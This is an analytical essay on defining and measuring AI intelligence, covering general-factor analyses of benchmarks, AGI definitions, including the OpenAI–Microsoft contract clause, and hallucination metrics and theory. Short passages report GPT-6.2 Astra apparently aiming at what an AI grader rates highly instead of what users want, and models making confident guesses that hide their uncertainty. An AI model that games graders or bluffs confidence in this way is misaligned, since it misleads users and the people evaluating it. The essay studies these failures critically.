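In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman reported that people who did well on one mental test tended to do well on others. He attributed this to a single general ability, which he called *g*. In modern test data, one number per person typically accounts for 40–60% of the variation in scores between people.

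Godfrey Thomson, another psychologist, showed in 1916 that the same pattern could arise without any general ability. Suppose the mind has 100 small, unrelated abilities, and each test draws on 50 of them at random. Any two tests will share about 25, so their scores will have a correlation of about 0.5. On five such tests, one number per person would capture about 60% of the differences in people's scores.

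Supporters of *g* point out that quite different sets of tests give people nearly the same *g* score, with correlations above 0.95. Thomson's account can explain that too, because two large sets of tests would draw on mostly the same small abilities.

*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) looks for a general factor in AI by treating models as the people taking the tests and benchmarks as the tests. Its table covers 14 benchmarks and 39 models released between February 2019 and December 2025, but only 246 of the 546 cells are filled because developers rarely report every score. Among the eight benchmarks with enough overlap, all 28 pairs correlate positively, from 0.42 to 0.96, with an average of 0.82.

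He then applied principal component analysis to models' scores on five benchmarks: MMLU (exam questions in many subjects), GSM8K, MATH (competition problems), HumanEval (short programming tasks) and GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science questions). This method finds the weighted total of the scores that best captures the differences between models, which he calls G. G would capture 100% of the differences if a single number determined a model's scores on all five benchmarks, and about 20% if the benchmarks were unrelated.

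| Models compared | Number of models | Benchmarks | Differences captured by G |
|---|---|---|---|
| All with complete scores | 19 | 5 | 90% |
| The same, after removing steady improvement over time | 19 | 5 | 77% |
| Released March 2023 to March 2024 | 7 | 5 | 92% |
| Released April to September 2024 | 7 | 5 | 77% |
| Released from September 2024 | 4 | 4 | 64% |

The 90% figure is inflated because it pools models released over several years. New models are better than old ones at nearly everything, so scores on all the benchmarks rise together. Krakauer fitted a straight line to each benchmark's scores over time and analysed only how far each model was above or below it. This reduced the figure to 77%, which still indicates a strong general factor.

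Krakauer argues that G then weakened because companies stopped following the same recipe. In 2023 they all made bigger models and trained them on more text. Later they specialised, and some models learned to reason at length before answering. This is plausible, but there is little evidence for it. The 64% comes from four models, too few for a statistical test, and he says he can't confirm a second factor. The drop from 92% to 77% comes from two groups of seven. Average scores also rose from 59% to 80% between those two periods, and when models get close to full marks, the remaining differences depend more on luck, which alone could weaken the correlations.

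Krakauer also subtracted G from the scores and found that seven of the ten pairs of benchmarks now correlated negatively, with an average of −0.24 across all ten. He reads this as a sign that models gain one skill at the expense of another, but most of the negative correlation comes from the subtraction itself. All five benchmarks count almost equally towards G, so each model's five remainders must add up to about zero. Five equally variable numbers that always add up to zero have an average correlation of −0.25, whether or not there is any trade-off. The positive correlations that remain between MATH and GPQA Diamond (0.59) and between GSM8K and HumanEval (0.53) are more informative.

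None of this shows whether Spearman or Thomson was right. Language models might do well on many tests because they share one way of reasoning, or because they all learned from much the same text. As Blili-Hamelin and colleagues say of human testing, this kind of analysis can show that a common cause is possible but can't rule out other explanations.

How much differences in values affect the ranking of models depends on the strength of the general factor, G. When G captures 90% of the differences between models, almost any sensible set of weights puts them in much the same order, so people with different values can agree about which model is ahead. If models keep specialising, people will agree less often.

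### Which humans, with which tools

Many definitions compare machines with humans, but the result depends on which tools the humans are allowed to use. Few people can multiply 48,317 by 7,906 in their heads, but many can on paper, and nearly everyone can with a phone. Krakauer argues that testing a model without its usual tools is like testing a literate person without letting them write. He concludes that intelligence belongs to the person and their tools together.

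The best argument for testing without tools is that tools can hide whose ability produced the result. In Block's example, Jones passes moves between two grandmasters, who serve as his tools. Together they play superb chess, but anyone who wanted to know about Jones's own ability would have to test Jones without them. Someone hiring an assistant cares about the assistant and its tools together, while someone studying how a model reasons cares about the model alone. Testers can run both versions, but they can't fairly give tools to only one side and call the result a comparison of machine and human intelligence.

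Anyone who defines machine intelligence by comparison with humans also has to choose which humans. Hendrycks and colleagues use a well-educated adult, and ARC Prize uses members of the public who completed the level. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has compared machines with the combined intellectual capability of all humanity. These standards differ widely. A machine that matched a typical graduate in law, medicine and engineering would lose to a specialist in each, while one that matched the best specialist in every field would be better than any person who has ever lived, since nobody is good at everything.

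Most benchmarks test one model working alone, whereas people do much of their thinking in groups. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues suggest that developers would build different systems if they aimed to match the abilities of a group instead of one person. The choice of comparison therefore affects what developers build as well as how they evaluate it.

### Tests that people drop once machines pass them

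In 1958 the AI pioneers Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon wrote that anyone who devised a successful chess machine would seem to have reached the core of human intellectual endeavour. In 1997 Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, and hardly anyone concluded that it was intelligent. The computer scientist Larry Tesler had already complained in about 1970 that "intelligence is whatever machines haven't done yet." If critics drop every test once a machine passes it, no result could show that they are wrong.

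People had a reason for dropping chess as a test of intelligence. They had valued it because they thought that playing well required a more general ability. Douglas Hofstadter, for example, guessed in *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979) that any program able to beat everyone at chess would be generally intelligent, and so might get bored with chess. Deep Blue won by examining about 200 million positions a second, and it couldn't do anything else. It showed that a machine can play chess well without general ability, even if the two often go together in people, so it would have been a mistake to keep treating chess as a test of intelligence.

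The argument that a test was a poor proxy for intelligence gets weaker as one system passes more tests. It was easy to believe this about chess when the winning program could only play chess. When a single model passes law exams, writes software and proves theorems, a critic has to explain why all those tests were poor proxies. Memorised answers might explain some of the results, but the critic needs evidence of memorisation.

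Definitions of AGI also shift in ways that make it easier to reach, as when Agüera y Arcas and Norvig treated arithmetic and facts as minor parts of it.

Critics can avoid the suspicion that they change the test whenever a machine passes by saying in advance what else a machine that passes should be able to do. Hofstadter did this for chess, and the outcome taught people something about the game. Chollet warned in 2019 that his puzzles might have shortcuts, so this wasn't an excuse invented later to justify harder versions. Still, replacing beaten tests with harder ones has become a joke. When results for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra came out in November 2026, the researcher Samuel Albanie wrote "arc-agi-3 is dead / long live arc-agi-4" (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*).

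### Definitions with money attached

OpenAI's charter, published in 2018, defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The advantages of this definition are that work covers a wide range of tasks and that employers have a reason to check the results they pay for. In 2005, the computer scientist Nils Nilsson proposed a similar measure, the fraction of human jobs that machines could do acceptably.

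One weakness of a definition based on "economically valuable work" is that it leaves out unpaid work, such as looking after one's own children. Another is that machines change what work is worth. If a machine translates documents for almost nothing, people stop paying much for translation, and translation becomes a smaller part of economically valuable work. A machine could keep taking over jobs, only for those jobs to stop counting for much. Avoiding this would require fixing the list of jobs and their value at a particular date.

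OpenAI's definition also mattered to its contract with Microsoft, its largest backer. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) describes a long-standing term under which Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology once OpenAI achieved AGI. The phrase "most economically valuable work" is too vague to determine when that has happened. In December 2024 the news site The Information reported that the companies had agreed in 2023 on a financial threshold, which required the systems to be able to generate the maximum total profits owed to the earliest investors, about $100 billion. According to The Decoder, the systems also had to outperform humans at most commercially valuable work.

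The profit condition is absurd as a definition of intelligence. If the investors had negotiated a profit threshold half as high, the same system would have counted as AGI at $50 billion. It still suited a contract, because accountants can check a profit figure but not whether a machine understands anything.

The terms have changed twice since then. In October 2025, OpenAI announced that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI (OpenAI, 2025). Microsoft would keep exclusive rights until AGI arrived, and its share of OpenAI's revenue until the panel confirmed it. OpenAI therefore stood to gain from an early declaration and Microsoft from a late one. Under the latest announced terms, dated 27 April 2026, the payments to Microsoft run until 2030, up to a fixed total, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress" (OpenAI, 2026). Microsoft keeps a non-exclusive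 licence until 2032, and the announcement doesn't mention AGI.

Willison inferred that the AGI clause no longer applied, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, has since confirmed it. At the September 2026 launch of GPT-6 Astra, which the company presented as the likely start of AGI, Brockman said the term no longer triggered anything in a contract. According to a report quoted in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026), he called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept". Siegler thinks AGI has become a marketing term. OpenAI can now announce AGI without costing Microsoft any money, so Microsoft has much less reason to object.

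A company with an interest in a definition shouldn't get to interpret the vague parts after seeing its own results, although that interest doesn't make the definition wrong.

### Intelligence without good judgement

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes long reviews of new AI models, began his review of GPT-6.2 Astra by saying that it has "very high intelligence" and "very low wisdom". He wrote that it solves extremely hard problems but has great trouble working out what the user wanted. He based this verdict on his own impressions and other users' reactions, most of them negative, rather than on a measurement. It raises the question of whether a system with bad judgement is less intelligent or has a different fault.

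That depends on the cause. If Astra can't identify what the user wants, it lacks an ability that belongs on most lists. Hendrycks and colleagues give two points for understanding what other people know and believe. But Mowshowitz also says that Astra is very good at producing what an AI grader would rate highly. If it can identify what the user wants and aims for the grade anyway, it is reaching a goal, but not the user's. Legg and Hutter's formula would give it a high score if the reward were the grade and a lower one if the reward were the user's satisfaction. A tester could check this by asking the model to state what the user wants before it starts work. If it answers correctly and then does something else, the problem isn't a lack of understanding.

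Blili-Hamelin and colleagues raise the possibility that intelligence includes judging which goals are worth having. Most AI researchers assume that it doesn't. Bostrom's standard illustration is a machine that is extremely good at its only goal, making as many paperclips as possible. There is some case for calling that machine stupid, since people call a man a fool for devoting his life brilliantly to something worthless. But if good goals were part of the definition, nobody could measure intelligence without first agreeing on what is good, and it would be harder to describe a machine that was dangerous because it was clever. Mowshowitz's two words are more useful because they let a reader accept one half of his verdict and dispute the other.

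Judgement is hard to measure, even when it has its own word. The research firm SemiAnalysis reported that Astra got 37.6% on GDPx, a benchmark with a separate score for alignment (roughly, doing what people want). The previous best was 9.3%, from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. Much of the gain came from healthcare and insurance tasks, where Astra asked for permission before acting and didn't leak personal data. Mowshowitz quotes this result and still calls Astra "pretty misaligned". Asking permission and working out what someone meant are both parts of good judgement, and a model can evidently be better at one than the other.

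### Replacing the concept with an exact one

The philosopher Rudolf Carnap thought that scientists could often stop arguing about what a vague word really means and replace it with a more exact concept. He called this explication and described it in *Logical Foundations of Probability* (1950). His examples include the step from "warm" to temperature, and the step from the everyday word "fish", which once included whales, to a zoological concept that doesn't. He gave four criteria for a good replacement:

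- *Similarity*: people can use the new concept in most of the cases where they used the old one. It doesn't have to match in every case, as the whales show.
- *Exactness*: there are precise rules for applying it.
- *Fruitfulness*: it appears in many general laws or theorems.
- *Simplicity*: it is as simple as the other three criteria allow.

Legg and Hutter's formula is fairly simple, and it is exact once someone has chosen the reference machine. It has led to theorems about ideal agents, but not to laws that predict how real systems behave. The definition from Hendrycks and colleagues is closer to ordinary usage, but it is less exact because testers choose their own questions.

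Fruitfulness is the hardest of the four criteria for a definition of intelligence to meet, because no intelligence score yet appears in laws like those that make temperature useful. A strong general factor would help, since one number would then predict a model's results on tests it hadn't taken.

Carnap held that a replacement for a vague concept isn't right or wrong, only more or less satisfactory. That leaves much less to argue about. A company that wants a model to cope with unfamiliar work can measure how efficiently it learns, and one that wants a research assistant can measure the model's existing knowledge, without either having to persuade the other. Both have to say what they want the measure for, so their values still affect the choice, but openly.

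The philosopher Peter Strawson objected that explication changes the subject. Someone who wonders whether machines are intelligent wants to know about intelligence, and a number with another meaning doesn't answer their question. Carnap replied that ordinary language is like a pocket knife, which is handy for many jobs but worse at each than a tool made for it. Carnap was right about science, but Strawson's worry applies whenever a company announces an "intelligence" score to the public, because readers will take the word in its ordinary sense. Physicists avoided this problem by not calling temperature "warmth", and AI researchers could also give their quantities new names.

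### Measuring generality instead

In *On the Measure of a Model*, Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025) propose that evaluators measure a model's generality instead of asking how intelligent it is. One of their objections to intelligence tests is that they don't predict what users care about. Models that do better on the ARC-AGI puzzles don't always do better on LMArena, a site where people compare answers from two models and vote for the one they prefer.

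People make three distinct assumptions when they test for intelligence, and each can be defined mathematically. In the definitions, f(t) is a model's performance on task t, from 0 to 1, and Q is a probability distribution over the tasks that may come up.

- *Generality* is the model's expected performance on a task drawn from Q, that is, the average of f(t) with likelier tasks counting for more.
- *Stability* assumes that a fixed set of tasks will go on representing what matters, and combines the scores on that set.
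- *Realism* assumes that the model has some hidden quality I, "intelligence", and that its performance on every task follows from I.

Dhar and colleagues argue that evaluators need only generality, not stability or realism. In their example, three engineers build robots to play handball, badminton and polo. The generality engineer trains for good average performance across all three. The stability engineer decides in advance that handball and badminton are the games that matter, and the robot fails at polo. The realism engineer tries to build in a general "athletic intelligence" and fails, because no finite list of numbers can capture the conflicting demands of the three games.

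The example doesn't prove much. The generality engineer succeeds because Dhar and colleagues told that engineer about all three games and the stability engineer about only two. Their claim about the realism engineer is also too strong. A list of three numbers, giving the robot's skill at each game, would meet their definition of a hidden quality, even though it would be an uninteresting kind of athletic intelligence.

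The weakest step comes when they argue that generality is necessary. They observe, correctly, that an average hides too much, since one model may fail only on easy tasks and another only on hard ones and both may get the same average. But they have just defined generality as an average. They now switch to a second measure, borrowed from earlier work by José Hernández-Orallo and colleagues. It starts from a curve, ψ(h), that gives the model's success rate at each level of difficulty h:

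S² = ∫ (h − h̄)² ψ(h) dh, and generality Γ = 1/S

Here h̄ is the average difficulty of the tasks the model succeeds at, and S is the spread of its successes around that average. A small spread gives a high Γ. The idea is that a general model should solve every task up to some difficulty and none above it.

Suppose Novice solves every task up to difficulty 1 and nothing harder, while Expert solves every task up to difficulty 10. For a model that solves everything up to difficulty H, S² equals H³/12.

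| Model | Solves everything up to | S | Γ = 1/S |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novice | 1 | 0.29 | 3.46 |
| Expert | 10 | 9.13 | 0.11 |

Novice scores about 32 times as high as Expert on generality, although Expert can do everything Novice can and much more. Evaluators could fix this by also reporting how much each model solves in total, but then generality in this sense isn't enough on its own, contrary to what Dhar and colleagues say.

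They could go back to the plain average, which is sensible to measure. They also fairly point out that an average over many independent tasks is a more reliable estimate than a score on one. That is a reason to use many tasks whether one calls the result generality or intelligence.

Dhar and colleagues follow Thomson in replying to people who believe in a real general ability. Models may do well on many tasks because the tasks overlap, and if so, there is no need to suppose a hidden quality as well, which they say would have no practical benefit. A well-supported theory of a hidden ability could be useful, though, because it could be used to predict performance on untested tasks, while an average describes only the tested ones. Nobody has such a theory for AI, so for now Dhar and colleagues lose little by doing without it.

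The average still depends on Q, which someone has to choose. Dhar and colleagues ask for a "diverse and representative" sample of tasks, which leaves open what the sample should represent. Suppose model A succeeds at 90% of coding tasks and 50% of translation tasks, and model B at 60% and 80%. For a software company whose work is four-fifths coding and one-fifth translation, A averages 82% and B 64%. For a translation agency with the opposite mix, A averages 58% and B 76%. The company and the agency would therefore disagree about which model is more general, even if they agreed on every score and on the definition of generality.

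## Hallucination and the ways of counting it

The software company and the translation agency want different skills from a model, but neither wants one that makes things up, so non-hallucination has some appeal as a proxy for intelligence. Testers can measure it by counting false answers, but the usual ways of counting can rank the same models in opposite orders.

### What counts as a hallucination

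A hallucination is a plausible false statement that a model presents as fact. For *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), a paper in *Nature*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked three chatbots what "PGGB" stands for. ChatGPT offered "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth", Claude described an investment fund, and DeepSeek answered "Perfect Guard Group Buy". All three were wrong, and none admitted that it didn't know. (One correct answer is the Production Guild of Great Britain.)

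Not every error is a hallucination. If DeepSeek had written "I'm not sure, but it may be Perfect Guard Group Buy", it would still have been wrong, but the reader would have known to check. A spelling mistake is an error too, but it doesn't give anyone a false belief.

A false statement is a lie only if the speaker believes it is false and makes it to mislead someone. A model may repeat a common misconception simply because it appeared often in its training text. An observer can count hallucinations without deciding what a model believes.

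A model can also contradict a document the user supplied. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (2025) gives the example of a model that reads "Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street in London". Asked where Holmes lives, it replies that he is a fictional character with no real address. The reply is true of the real world but contradicts the passage. The paper proposes treating all hallucination as inaccurate modelling of a world, so this reply is a hallucination only if the user was asking about the world of the stories. Many early tests compared a model's summary with the original article, so they measured faithfulness to the article rather than truth.

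A model that guesses a birthday and gets it right hasn't hallucinated, although it did exactly what it does when it guesses wrong. Counting false statements therefore leaves out lucky guesses.

Researchers don't all use the word this way. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2025), in *Language models should be subject to repeatable, open, domain-contextualized hallucination benchmarking*, say that the field has no settled operational definition. Their own definition covers any unhedged statement that an expert judges incoherent, incorrect or unverified. By that standard, a model that correctly tells a Californian how to register to vote, but cites no source, has hallucinated. According to *What Hallucinations Have We Measured* (2026), only 35% of recent papers on the subject define hallucination as confident incorrectness. Two papers that report hallucination rates for the same model can therefore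 be measuring largely different things.

*What Hallucinations Have We Measured* also divides confident wrong answers into two types by asking the question again with different wording or settings. If any version gets the right answer, the paper calls the original error a semantic illusion, which suggests that the model had the information but failed to use it. If none does, the paper calls the error a confabulation, which suggests that the model never had the information.

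### Shameless guesses

The blogger Scott Alexander dislikes the word "hallucination" because it makes AI models sound mad. In Astral Codex Ten's *Shameless Guesses, Not Hallucinations* (2026), he compares them to pupils taking an exam. A pupil who doesn't know the answer to a multiple-choice question guesses, because a guess, unlike a blank, might earn a mark. The same logic applies to harder questions, such as who negotiated a treaty. A pupil could always write "John Smith", the name of about one American in 10,000, and might gain one extra mark in a school career. Hardly any pupils do this, because getting caught is embarrassing, but embarrassment doesn't deter models, so they write "John Smith" every time.

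Alexander first wanted to call these answers lies. He says that researchers have found activity associated with deception inside models that are hallucinating. Friends talked him out of it because the model isn't hiding a better answer. It gives its best guess while having some indication that the guess is probably wrong. On this account, the model misleads people about its confidence, not about its best guess. The internal evidence is suggestive at most, since the same activity might occur whenever a model invents something, including a story that a user requested.

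"Shameless guess" describes the PGGB answers well, but it doesn't fit semantic illusions or common misconceptions. In a semantic illusion, the model gives the right answer when the question is rephrased, so it could have done better than guess. When a model repeats a misconception that appears thousands of times in its training data, it has good reason to be confident.

Alexander also says that training rewards correct guesses and doesn't punish wrong ones. That isn't quite true of pretraining, the initial stage, in which the model learns to predict the next word. Any probability the model gives to a wrong word is probability it can't give to the right one, so pretraining penalizes overconfidence. His description is more accurate for later stages, when developers grade whole answers as right or wrong. Kalai and colleagues explain the two stages separately.

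### Why pretraining produces false statements

Kalai and colleagues prove that a model trained only on true statements will generally still write some false ones. Their proof compares writing statements with the easier task of judging whether a statement is valid.

Imagine a test in which half the items are true statements of the kind in the training text, and half are false but plausible statements picked at random. Any language model can be turned into a judge for this test, because it gives every statement a probability. The judge calls a statement valid if its probability is above a certain cutoff and invalid otherwise. The theorem says that a model that makes a poor judge must also write falsehoods:

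error rate in writing ≥ 2 × (error rate in judging) − V/E − δ

- **V** is the number of valid plausible statements, and **E** is the number of false ones. The cutoff is 1/E.
- **δ** (delta) compares the model's own writing with the training text. It is the difference between the shares of each that consist of statements above the cutoff.

The factor of 2 comes from two kinds of misjudgement. Each false statement makes up 1/(2E) of the test. If the judge labels it valid, the model writes it with a probability above 1/E, more than twice its share of the test. If the judge labels a true statement invalid, the model writes that statement too rarely. When δ is small, the missing probability goes mostly to other statements below the cutoff, nearly all of which are false.

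If someone's birthday never appears in the training text, and we assume for now that the model has to name a date, it can do no better than give each of the 365 dates a probability of 1/365. There are 364 false dates, so the cutoff is 1/364. Every date's probability is just below that, so the judge calls them all invalid. It is right about the false half of the test and wrong about the true half, so its error rate is 1/2. V/E is 1/364 and δ is 0, so by the theorem the model must name a wrong date at least 363 times in 364. It actually does so 364 times in 365, which is almost the same.

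Pretraining keeps δ small. If a model gave too little probability overall to the statements above the cutoff, scaling up their probabilities would improve its predictions, and training would make that change. A model that answered "I don't know" to everything would never state a falsehood, but it would predict text very poorly, because people rarely write that.

### Facts that appear only once

The paper's best-known result applies this to facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays. If 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training text, a pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

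Suppose a model's training text mentions ten birthdays: Einstein's five times, Marie Curie's three times, and two other people's once each. Two of the ten mentions, or 20%, are one-offs. Alan Turing found that the share of one-offs in a sample estimates the chance that the next item will be new. Here, about 20% of further mentions would be of people the model hasn't seen. Ten mentions are far too few for a reliable estimate, but training text contains millions. Training gives the model no information about the unseen people's birthdays. The proof, in the supplement to *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, relies on the fact that nothing would change if someone drew those birthdays at random after training. The model still names dates for these people about as often as its training text would, and nearly all of the dates are wrong.

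The full bound has some correction terms. With a probability of at least 99%,

error rate ≥ s − 2/m − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

where s is the share of training examples that are one-offs, m is the number of wrong answers available for each question (364 for birthdays), and N is the number of training examples. If s is 20% and δ is 0, the bound guarantees an error rate of only about 8% with a million examples, but about 19% with a billion. Kalai and colleagues also describe a model that meets all the conditions and gets no more than about 20% wrong, so the bound can't be raised much.

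The result depends on several assumptions:

- Correct answers are random and unrelated to one another. A model can't work out one person's birthday from another's.
- The training text contains no errors, and there is only one way to write each answer. Kalai and colleagues expect more hallucination when either condition fails.
- Questions come up in the same proportions as in the training text. If users asked only about Einstein, the one-offs wouldn't matter.
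- δ is small. This is reasonable for a model straight after pretraining, but later training can change it.

Because of the last assumption, the theorem doesn't imply that finished products must hallucinate. In the 2025 preprint of *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai and colleagues point out that a system could answer only what it can find in a database or work out with a calculator, reply "I don't know" to everything else, and never hallucinate.

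One-off facts don't explain every hallucination either. Models often invent academic references, although most real references appear in many places. When researchers asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in DEEPSEEK, it answered 2 or 3 in ten trials, but the correct answer is 1. The model received the word in chunks, such as "D", "EEP", "SEE" and "K", which makes letters hard to count. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons at length before answering, spelled the word out and got it right. Kalai and colleagues attribute such cases to a poor model rather than missing data.

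### Exams with no penalty for wrong answers

Developers can use later training to teach a model to say "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues argue that developers don't do this enough because they choose between models largely by accuracy. Accuracy gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an abstention, so a model's best strategy is always to answer, however unsure it is. If it has no idea when someone was born, for example, saying "10 September" still has a 1 in 365 chance of earning a point.

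"Why Language Models Hallucinate" examined how ten influential benchmarks treat abstention. Nine gave no credit for it. The tenth, WildBench, uses a language model to score replies to real users on a scale up to ten. Its instructions suggest 3 or 4 for a reply that doesn't help the user and 5 or 6 for a fair reply with some factual errors, so "I don't know" may score lower than a hallucination.

OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a post about the same research, argues that adding a few hallucination tests won't help while hundreds of accuracy tests reward guessing. Three of the paper's four authors work or have worked at OpenAI, so they have seen how a large developer selects models. But the paper doesn't show how much of today's hallucination this incentive causes. Showing that would require comparing similar models trained under different scoring rules. Kalai and colleagues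 also acknowledge that hallucination has fallen substantially since early models. It fell while accuracy was the usual measure.

### Formulas for the same answers

Testers can classify answers to factual questions as correct (c), incorrect (i), partly correct (p) or abstentions (a). Most disagreement is about how to combine the four counts.

- **Accuracy** = c ÷ (c + i + p + a).
- **Hallucination rate** = i ÷ (i + p + a), the share of responses that were wrong among those that were not correct. The **non-hallucination rate** is one minus this.
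- **Net score** = 100 × (c − i) ÷ (c + i + p + a). It runs from −100 to 100, and abstentions count zero.

These definitions come from *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), which describes a benchmark from the testing company Artificial Analysis. OpenAI's post instead uses "rate of hallucination" to mean the share of all questions that a model answers wrongly.

The net score is one case of a more general penalty rule. Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence is above some threshold t. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points. If the model's chance of being right is q, its expected score for answering is

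q − (1 − q) × t/(1 − t) = (q − t)/(1 − t)

which is positive exactly when q is greater than t. With t at 0.5, a wrong answer costs 1 point, as in the net score. With t at 0.75 it costs 3 points, and with t at 0.9 it costs 9. (The 2025 preprint misprints the middle figure as 2.) With t at 0 there is no penalty, and the rule is the same as accuracy. The American SAT used to deduct marks for wrong answers for the same reason.

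OpenAI's post gives results for two of its small models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions with one right answer each. The table adds an imaginary system that always abstains. All figures are per 100 questions, and none of the answers were partly correct.

| | o4-mini | GPT-5-mini | Always abstains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 24 | 22 | 0 |
| Wrong | 75 | 26 | 0 |
| Abstained | 1 | 52 | 100 |
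| **Accuracy** | 24% | 22% | 0% |
| **Hallucination rate** | 75/76 = 99% | 26/78 = 33% | 0% |
| **Net score** (t = 0.5) | −51 | −4 | 0 |
| **Score if a wrong answer costs 3** (t = 0.75) | −201 | −56 | 0 |
| **Score if a wrong answer costs ½** (t = ⅓) | −13.5 | 9 | 0 |

o4-mini ranks first by accuracy, GPT-5-mini second and the useless system last. Ranking the same graded answers by hallucination rate or net score reverses the order.

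The choice between the two real models is still easy. GPT-5-mini scores higher whenever the penalty for a wrong answer is more than 2/49 of a point, or about 4% of the credit for a right one, and few people who rely on the answers would set it lower. The useless system overtakes GPT-5-mini only when the penalty is more than 22/26 of a point, or about 85%. Someone looking for quiz answers may well set the penalty below that, while a pharmacist checking doses would set it far higher.

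When Artificial Analysis launched its benchmark in 2025, a system that always abstained would have had a net score of 0 and ranked fourth out of 36 models. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and suggest a half-point penalty as one remedy. With that penalty, GPT-5-mini ranks first in the table, which seems the most sensible of the five results.

The hallucination rate also leaves out the questions that a model got right. Suppose that, of 100 questions, Expert answers 90 correctly, gets 5 wrong and abstains on 5, while Novice gets 10 right, 5 wrong and abstains on 85. Both give five wrong answers, but Expert's hallucination rate is 50% and Novice's is about 6%. The rate measures how often a model answers wrongly instead of abstaining when it lacks the right answer, not how often a user will read something false.

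Current results show the same effect. In December 2026, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* page listed Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 first for both accuracy (79%) and net score (67). These figures imply that it answered about 12% of questions wrongly, more than half of those it didn't get right. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had the lowest hallucination rate, at 4%.

### Telling the model how it will be scored

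Penalizing wrong answers is a little unfair if the question doesn't mention the penalty, so Kalai and colleagues suggest stating the scoring rule in each question. They tested the idea in February 2026 on all 4,326 SimpleQA questions, using Google's Gemini 3 Pro, OpenAI's GPT-5, xAI's Grok 4 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5.

They wanted to know whether different scoring rules would encourage a developer to adopt a simple remedy for hallucination. The model answers each question twice, independently, and checks whether its two answers agree. If they do, it gives the first one. Otherwise it answers "I don't know". The idea is that a model making up a birthday will probably make up a different one the second time.

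Each cell in the table gives the score without the remedy and then with it, per 100 questions.

| Model | Accuracy, rule not stated | Accuracy, rule stated | Net score, rule not stated | Net score, rule stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71 → 61 | 71 → 73 | 43 → 52 | 46 → 55 |
| GPT-5 | 49 → 42 | 50 → 51 | 5 → 28 | 18 → 30 |
| Grok 4 | 49 → 36 | 49 → 51 | 2 → 21 | 22 → 26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37 → 34 | 46 → 47 | 7 → 14 | 14 → 17 |

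When the rule wasn't stated, the remedy reduced every model's accuracy because it discarded some correct answers, so a developer who cared only about accuracy would have rejected it. When the rule was stated, the remedy improved every score.

The accuracy gains in the second column are less impressive than they look because they came from a second attempt, not from saying "I don't know" more often. Those runs had no penalty for wrong answers, so abstaining could not improve the score, and the researchers instead had the model pick the better of its two answers.

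The net scores are better evidence. They rose with the remedy whether or not the rule was stated, so penalizing errors is enough to give developers a reason to adopt the remedy, even if the models aren't told about the penalty. Without the remedy, stating the rule alone raised Grok 4's net score from 2 to 22 and GPT-5's from 5 to 18, because the models abstained more when told that errors would be penalized.

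The models still didn't abstain enough. When the question specified a penalty of 3 or 9 points for a wrong answer, all four scored below zero without the remedy, so each would have done better by refusing every question.

The researchers also ran GPT-5-mini and o4-mini again. With no scoring rule stated, o4-mini's accuracy was 20.6% and GPT-5-mini's was 16.0%. When the instructions said that only correct answers would earn credit and encouraged a best guess, GPT-5-mini's accuracy rose to 21.8%, while o4-mini's was 20.2%. So o4-mini had led because it guessed more readily, not because it had more knowledge.

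The change in instructions cut GPT-5-mini's abstentions from 63.2% of questions to 1.5% and raised its wrong answers from 20.8% to 76.7%. Its hallucination rate therefore rose from 25% to 98%, although the model and the questions were the same. Fewer than one in ten of the extra answers were right, so the model had mostly been right to abstain. A hallucination rate describes a model under particular instructions, so a comparison between two models is fair only if both received the same instructions.

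Telling a model how sure it should be before answering makes a test fairer but less realistic. People rarely specify this when they ask a chatbot a question. They expect it to work out that a mistake about a lift's weight limit is more serious than a mistake about an acronym, and a test that supplies the threshold doesn't measure whether the model can do that.

### How AA-Omniscience works

Many current comparisons of hallucination use the AA-Omniscience benchmark. Its first version, from November 2025, had 6,000 questions on 42 topics in business, health, law, software engineering, the humanities and social sciences, and science, engineering and mathematics. Jackson and colleagues chose these fields partly because they account for 44% of American wages.

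A program built on GPT-5 wrote the questions from authoritative sources, such as official documentation, and then revised or removed the bad ones. "Which case addressed remoteness of damage in contract law?" has many possible answers, so the program changed it to "Which Privy Council case decided in 2020 addressed remoteness of damage in contract law?" It removed a question about when a web page was last edited, because that tests knowledge of the page rather than the subject. Jackson and colleagues also tried the questions on models from many developers to make sure the set was hard enough.

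Models answer from memory, without web search or other tools. Their instructions are to give only the answer, and include a statement that admitting ignorance is better than answering incorrectly. This indicates that the scoring rule penalizes errors, but not by how much.

Another language model then compares each answer with the stored one. One question asks for the heating value of coal coke in million Btu per short ton, to one decimal place.

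| Reply | Grade |
|---|---|
| "24.8" | Correct |
| "25" | Partly correct, because it is accurate but not detailed enough |
| "28.0 million Btu per short ton" | Incorrect |
| "I'm not certain of the exact value without checking" | Not attempted |

Some of the grading rules are debatable. If a model answers that it doesn't know who proposed a thought experiment but that it could have been Alvin Goldman or Carl Ginet, the grader records no attempt, even though Ginet is the right answer. If the stored answer is software version 1.5.0 and the model answers 1.5, the grader marks it incorrect, which counts as a hallucination, though most people would call the answer incomplete.

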